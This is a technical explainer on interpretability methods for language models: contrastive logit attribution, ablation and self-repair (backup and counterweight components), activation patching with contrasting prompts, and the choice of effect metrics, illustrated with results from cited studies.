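An implausible alternative is the easiest problem to detect, because it shows in the model's probabilities. If the logit gap is 10, the chosen token is about 22,000 times as likely as the alternative. Comparing "cup" with "seventeen" after "She poured the milk into the" mostly identifies the components that favor a noun there. One check is to replace "seventeen" with another word that makes no sense in that position. If the ranking of components barely changes, the comparison explains why "cup" suits the sentence, not why the model chose it over a plausible alternative.

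Frequency can also dominate a comparison through the constants $k_a$ and $k_b$ that the final normalisation adds to the logits. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that in GPT-2 small these constants had a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency. They then removed the bias that produces the constants and measured the KL divergence between the model's average predictions and the frequencies of words in its training text:

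| GPT-2 model | With the bias | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The constants matter much less in the larger models. In a small model, $k_a - k_b$ should have its own row in the table of contributions. If it accounts for most of the gap, the model would lean toward the same action on any prompt, and the heads and neurons explain little of the preference. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses the same constants to measure how likely GPT-2 is to produce a token regardless of the prompt.

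Many newer models have no such constants, but their components can still favour common tokens. To check for this, an analyst can measure the same logit difference on a few hundred unrelated prompts. If a component contributes about as much there as on the prompt of interest, its contribution probably depends on the pair of words, not on the prompt. Choosing an alternative of similar frequency removes much of the problem.

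The last sign appears only after a second comparison. Suppose an analyst compares "cup" with "glass", then with "mug", and gets these contributions from two heads:

| Head | "Cup" minus "glass" | "Cup" minus "mug" |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| V | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Neither ranking explains why the model chose "cup" over other vessels in general. The reversal may reflect a real difference between the vessels, since people drink cold milk from a glass and hot milk from a mug. It may also come from a difference in word frequency or from other uses of the word "glass". Yin and Neubig's groups of similar alternatives suggest that near-synonyms often produce similar explanations, so a reversal is a good reason to look more closely, although their evidence concerns input words. The analyst could compare "cup" with a named set of vessels instead. If the ranking then depends on which vessels are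 in the set, reporting the separate comparisons is better than choosing one.

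## Testing whether a credited component causes the choice

A contrastive contribution comes from one ordinary run of the network. It shows what a component added directly to the logit difference in that run, but not what the difference would have been without the component, because removing it also changes the input of every later component that uses its output. Deleting rows from the table for components A, B and C worked only because the example assumed that the other rows would stay the same, an assumption that often fails in trained networks.

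### Direct, indirect and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem using three terms from the study of causation. The total effect of replacing a component's output is the change in the result when the rest of the network can respond. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original output. The indirect effect is the change that reaches the result through later components.

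Every change in the logits has to arrive through some component's direct contribution. So if $C_c$ is the contribution of component $c$ to a logit difference, setting the component's output to zero changes the difference by

$$\Delta(z_a - z_b) = -C_c + \sum_{l}\Delta C_l$$

where the sum covers the changes in the contributions of all later components $l$. (This holds exactly if the normalisation scale $\sigma$ stays frozen.) An attribution table predicts only the first term. Four invented components show how far off it can be:

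| What happens after the removal | Contribution before it | Change in later contributions | Change in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later components don't respond | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| A later component no longer has to cancel the output | 2 | +2 | 0 |
| Other components partly make up for the loss | 2 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Later components lose an input they needed | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Researchers define "direct effect" differently. *HydraHead* (2026) measures a head's direct effect by freezing the later attention layers but letting the later MLP layers respond, so the result can differ from the head's contribution in an attribution table.

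McGrath and colleagues expected ablation, which replaces a component's output to see what changes, to do at least as much damage as the direct contributions indicated, because it removes the contribution and may also break later computations. In a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model, ablation did less damage than this for most layers and prompts. The two measures agreed well only in the late layers, where few components remain that could respond. The researchers compared the top token with the average of the vocabulary, so a shift shared by all tokens can't explain the mismatch.

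### Later layers that erase an output

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of erasure in GELU-4L, a model with only four layers. To track what became of a head's output $o$, they measured how much of it the residual stream $r$ still contained at each later point:

$$\frac{r\cdot o}{o\cdot o}$$

A value of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means it is gone. For head 0.2, the value stayed near 1 through layer 1, then dropped to 0.12 after layer 2's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2, and together they typically removed about 91 percent of its output.

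To check whether the six heads would have written in that direction anyway, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output from the values these heads read, but left it in the residual stream. The erasure mostly stopped, and the measure stayed at 0.91 after layer 2. The six heads were therefore reading head 0.2's output and writing a negative copy of it.

An attribution table lists a head's output and its negative copy under different heads. When Janiak and colleagues attributed the logit difference between the model's two most likely tokens to individual components, the erasing heads' response cancelled about 61 percent of head 0.2's contribution on average. Naming an alternative did not prevent this, since they were comparing the top token with the runner-up.

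They then wrote four prompts on which the table would mislead an analyst. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model scored "bottom" 1.07 higher than "top", and head 0.2 got substantial credit. But the head got about the same credit when they fed it unrelated text, so it wasn't responding to the cupboard. The credit of other highly ranked heads changed sharply with the unrelated text.

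Janiak and colleagues conclude that the head doesn't directly contribute to these predictions. I would say only that its contribution is constant and that later heads remove much of it.

The researchers picked the four tokens because the head's usual output favours them, so the prompts show that attribution can mislead but not how often. They advise testing prompts with different correct answers and adding patching experiments.

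Something similar happens in larger models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's output tended to point partly against the output of the layer before it. When they scaled a layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition grew or shrank almost in proportion. The next layer reversed some directions almost completely and reinforced others.

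Patrawala and colleagues measured whole output vectors, so we can't tell from their results how much credit an attribution table would misassign. The pattern was also strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, while the largest direct contributions often come later. It was absent in GPT-2, so lessons from GPT-2 may not apply to newer models.

### Components that make up for a loss

McGrath and colleagues traced much of their mismatch to later layers compensating for a removed layer. They gave the Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed a layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top token, but they lowered it less when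 an attention layer that supported the token was removed.

In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost contribution. A layer with a contribution of 2 would then appear to contribute only 0.6 in an ablation. Wang and colleagues had seen similar "backup" heads in GPT-2 and suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the effect also appears in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout.

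Backup heads are hard to find by removing one head at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify GPT-2 small's eight known backup heads from the indirect-object task. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone placed a backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head only 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main name movers were removed raised this to 94 percent.

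An ablation that shows a drop of 0.6 instead of 2 fits two different accounts of what the component was doing:

| Later component | Its contribution before the removal | Its contribution after the removal | Change in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counterweight that always opposes the head | −1.4 | 0 | −0.6 |
| A backup that replaces the head | 0 | +1.4 | −0.6 |

If the later component is a counterweight, the head and the response it triggers add only 0.6 together in the ordinary run, so the ablation fairly measures the head's net effect. If the later component is a backup, the head contributes 2 in the ordinary run, and the ablation understates its role. Computing the later component's contribution before and after the ablation distinguishes the two cases.

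In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most apparent repair comes from counterweights. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the verdict. They then moved these neurons' activations in steps from the value for a true statement to the value for a matching false one, rather than deleting the neurons. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switched on after a loss should do nothing at first and then jump. Of those 68 units, 52 were counterweights. Lines fitted to three of the steps also predicted the responses at the steps in between, with a typical error of 9 percent of each unit's range.

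This is good evidence that counterweights are common, but Ahmad and colleagues go further and propose them as the single explanation of self-repair. They chose the 81 units because their weights write words about truth or falsehood, so the units may not be typical. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of response when it removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one. The backup response grew, and the heads that suppress copying did so less strongly. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads also weakened the suppression, but didn't trigger the backup response.

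Normalisation can also produce some repair, because removing a large output usually lowers $\sigma$, which scales up the remaining outputs. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) attribute part of self-repair to this rescaling and describe self-repair overall as noisy. Ahmad and colleagues found that the rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked.

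### Wrong signs in mathematics

The opposite failure occurs when a component has no direct contribution but affects the choice through later components. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* contains examples of both failures. It covers solutions that go wrong because the model writes a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated every product in a determinant correctly but wrote one wrong sign, and got 323 instead of 83.

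Such errors suit a contrastive analysis because there are only two plausible options. The researchers replayed each solution up to the token before the wrong sign and measured the wrong sign's lead over the right one. They did this for five models on two tasks, determinants of 4-by-4 matrices and integration by parts. They then set the output of individual attention heads to zero:

| Head | Task | Direct contribution to the wrong sign's lead | Change in the lead without it | Change in a second test |
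|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 60.5 | Integration | About 0 | −1.01 | −0.45 |
| Gemma 60.4 | Integration | About 0 | +1.36 | +0.51 |
| Phi 36.33 | Determinants | 2.89 | −0.46 | +0.01 |
| Phi 36.33 | Integration | 3.99 | −0.23 | −0.04 |

The second test used new problems for Gemma and repeated the original experiment for Phi. An attribution table would have left out the two Gemma heads, although one supports the wrong sign and the other opposes it. The study concludes that both heads act through later MLP layers. The Phi head had a larger direct contribution than any of Phi's MLP layers, but removing it made almost no difference.

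The MLP layers with the most credit did better in some models. The researchers removed the part of these layers' outputs that distinguishes plus from minus, from all the credited layers at once, and did the same to 40 random sets of five layers. On new determinant errors, the wrong sign's lead changed by these amounts:

| Model | Credited layers | Average of random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.25 | −0.67 |
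| Qwen-2.5-72B | −2.52 | −0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −1.24 | +0.49 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Phi-4-14B | −0.19 | −2.70 |

In Phi, randomly chosen layers affected the choice far more than the credited ones did. Without the random sets, an analyst might have attributed the credited layers' small effect to compensation and kept believing that those layers caused the choice.

### Locating an error and correcting it

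The researchers also tried to correct wrong minus signs by subtracting the direction that represents "minus" at the layers they had identified. At the highest dose, this changed 21 of 26 integration errors in Llama and 69 of 91 in Mistral, but only 4 of 108 in Phi. A random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923 errors across the whole experiment, so general disruption doesn't explain the successes.

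But the intervention removed minus signs whether or not they were wrong. On determinant problems in Llama, it broke 131 of the 138 correct minus signs tested and none of the 72 correct plus signs. The researchers had found where the model produces minus signs, not where the sign errors originate. Copying average activations from correct solutions into incorrect ones corrected almost none of the errors.

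The study measures localisation by how often the written sign's lead peaks in the last quarter of the network. The lead peaked there for at least 70 percent of errors in every model, so this measure couldn't help much in predicting which models would be easy to correct. Ablation didn't predict this reliably either. Removing the credited layers barely changed the average lead in Mistral or Phi, yet Mistral was among the easiest models to change and Phi was the hardest. Phi was harder to change partly because its wrong signs had a very large median lead of 17.8 on determinants.

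### What to put in the component's place

A researcher can replace a component's output with zero, with its average over many prompts, or with its output on a similar prompt. If the new output is $\tilde o_c$, the predicted direct change is

$$\frac{d\cdot(\tilde o_c - o_c)}{\sigma}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two unembedding vectors and layer normalisation needs the same correction as before. Only replacement with zero should remove exactly the amount in the attribution table. Suppose a head adds 3 to "Paris" over "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in", 1 on an average prompt, and −2 after "The Colosseum is in":

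| Replacement | Head's new contribution | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3 |
| Average | 1 | −2 |
| Output on the Colosseum prompt | −2 | −5 |

An analyst who used the average but expected a change of −3 would wrongly conclude that other components had made up for a third of the loss.

A component may never output zero in normal use, so replacing its output with zero can make later components behave in ways they otherwise never would. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the component's average output a slightly more principled replacement, because zero has no special meaning. They prefer its output on a similar prompt to both, since the component really produces that output and the replacement changes only what differs between the prompts. Tests that use the average or a similar prompt miss components that contribute the same amount on every prompt.

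### A contrasting input

With a second prompt, the analyst compares two inputs as well as two actions, and the choice of input can determine which actions to compare. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, pair "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in". The correct answers are "Paris" and "Rome", so the natural quantity to measure on both prompts is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses the same definition, with the difference expected to be positive on the first prompt and negative on the second.

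Which components patching finds depends on the second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of". The landmark stays the same, and the comparison is between the answers "Rome" and "Italy". Patching between these prompts should find the components that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves, but not those that identify the Colosseum.

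An older method adds random noise to the embeddings of the key words instead of using a second prompt. Noise doesn't point to a particular wrong answer, so the researcher has to choose one. It can also disrupt the mechanism under study. In the indirect-object task, GPT-2's name movers normally attend mostly to the correct name. After Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second mention of the subject, the heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names. When they replaced that mention with the other name, the heads still attended mostly to one name, but switched which one.

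Patching an activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run tests whether the original activation was necessary for "Paris". Patching in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient to restore "Paris". If either of two heads can supply the answer, replacing one in the Eiffel Tower run changes nothing, but restoring one in the Colosseum run brings the answer back. If both heads are required, replacing one removes the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Patching in both directions therefore helps reveal backup components.

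### The test, step by step

1. Choose the comparison action and the replacement, and calculate the predicted change before running the test.
2. Replace the component's output, let the later components respond, and measure the same logit difference.
3. Compare the predicted and observed changes. If they disagree, recompute the later components' contributions to see which ones changed.
4. Repeat the comparison with a second alternative.
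5. Repeat the test with random components of the same kind, preferably from the same layers.
6. Record how often the network's choice changes, as well as how far the logit difference moves.

Checking the second alternative helps distinguish a specific effect from general damage. In the three-action example, removing component C should reduce forward's lead over left by 2 and leave its lead over right unchanged. If both leads shrink, the removal may have made the network less certain overall.

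Random components are a fairly weak control, because most components contribute little to any one choice. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) studied individual neurons and single channels of attention heads in a model the size of GPT-2 small. Keeping eight credited components at the final position and setting the others there to zero typically produced the same token. Keeping eight random components never did so in 115 predictions. This is strong evidence that the credited components matter, but eight others with equally large outputs might also have worked.

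Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for attention heads that help a model answer questions about a fact hidden in a long text. They scored each head by its direct contribution to the answer's logit from the relevant passage, minus its contribution from an equal length of other text. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B cut the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero, while disabling random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. As a harder control, they disabled the 50 lowest-scoring heads, which also made large contributions to the answer's logit, but mostly from the wrong parts of the text. This did no more harm than disabling random heads.

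That test is evidence that the heads cause the choice as a group, but not that each head does. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching instead of direct contribution, the two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. A head can rank in the top 50 by direct contribution and still have little effect on its own.

### Measuring the effect

Zhang and Nanda tested whether the choice of metric changes which parts of a network seem important. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL and restored the original outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at each word of the prompt. An influential earlier study had located factual recall at the last token of the subject. The table shows the total effect at that token divided by the total effect at the middle tokens of the subject:

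| How they altered the prompt | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompt | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With matched prompts, probability makes the last token look over four times as important as the middle tokens, while the logit difference makes them look nearly equal. Under noise, the two metrics rank the positions differently. The true ratio is unknown, so the experiment shows how much the result depends on the metric, but not which metric is right.

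Probability can also miss components that work against the answer. With a matched prompt, the altered run of the indirect-object task gave the original answer a probability of 0.03. Restoring a component that opposes this answer could therefore lower its probability by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall of about 0.027. Head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, lowered the probability by 0.022, so it was not detected. The logit difference has no lower limit, and using it detected both negative name movers.

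This problem depends on the direction of patching. Zhang and Nanda restored original activations in an altered run, where the answer was already unlikely. The answer is more likely in the original run, so altering activations there would leave more room for its probability to rise or fall.

Probability is still useful because it shows whether an intervention affects what the model is likely to write, while a logit difference can fall from 10 to 8 with almost no effect on behaviour. The probabilities of several acceptable answers can also be added. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses logit differences for tasks with one correct and one incorrect token, and probability differences for its other tasks.

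KL divergence compares the whole output distribution before and after an intervention, so it can reveal effects on tokens outside the chosen pair. Zhang and Nanda consider it a reasonable metric, and it detected both negative name movers with matched prompts. It also penalises changes in either direction. A researcher who keeps the components that favour the answer and drops those that oppose it can make the logit difference larger than in the full model, which looks like a success, but KL divergence treats this as a departure from the model's normal behaviour. However, it also includes changes unrelated to the task, and its size doesn't show which token gained.

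KL divergence can also cause numerical trouble. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reported infinite values for Pythia-160M because the computer rounded some tiny probabilities to zero. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) checked the scores of 32,477 connections between components in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. At ordinary 32-bit precision, 19.3 percent of the scores were either negative, which is mathematically impossible, or wrong by more than a tenth. These errors hardly affected the ranking, and the top 1,000 connections were all correctly identified. But at one of the two 16-bit precisions tested, about 15 percent of the top 1,000 were wrong. An analyst who uses KL divergence to show that a component has no effect should therefore check the precision.
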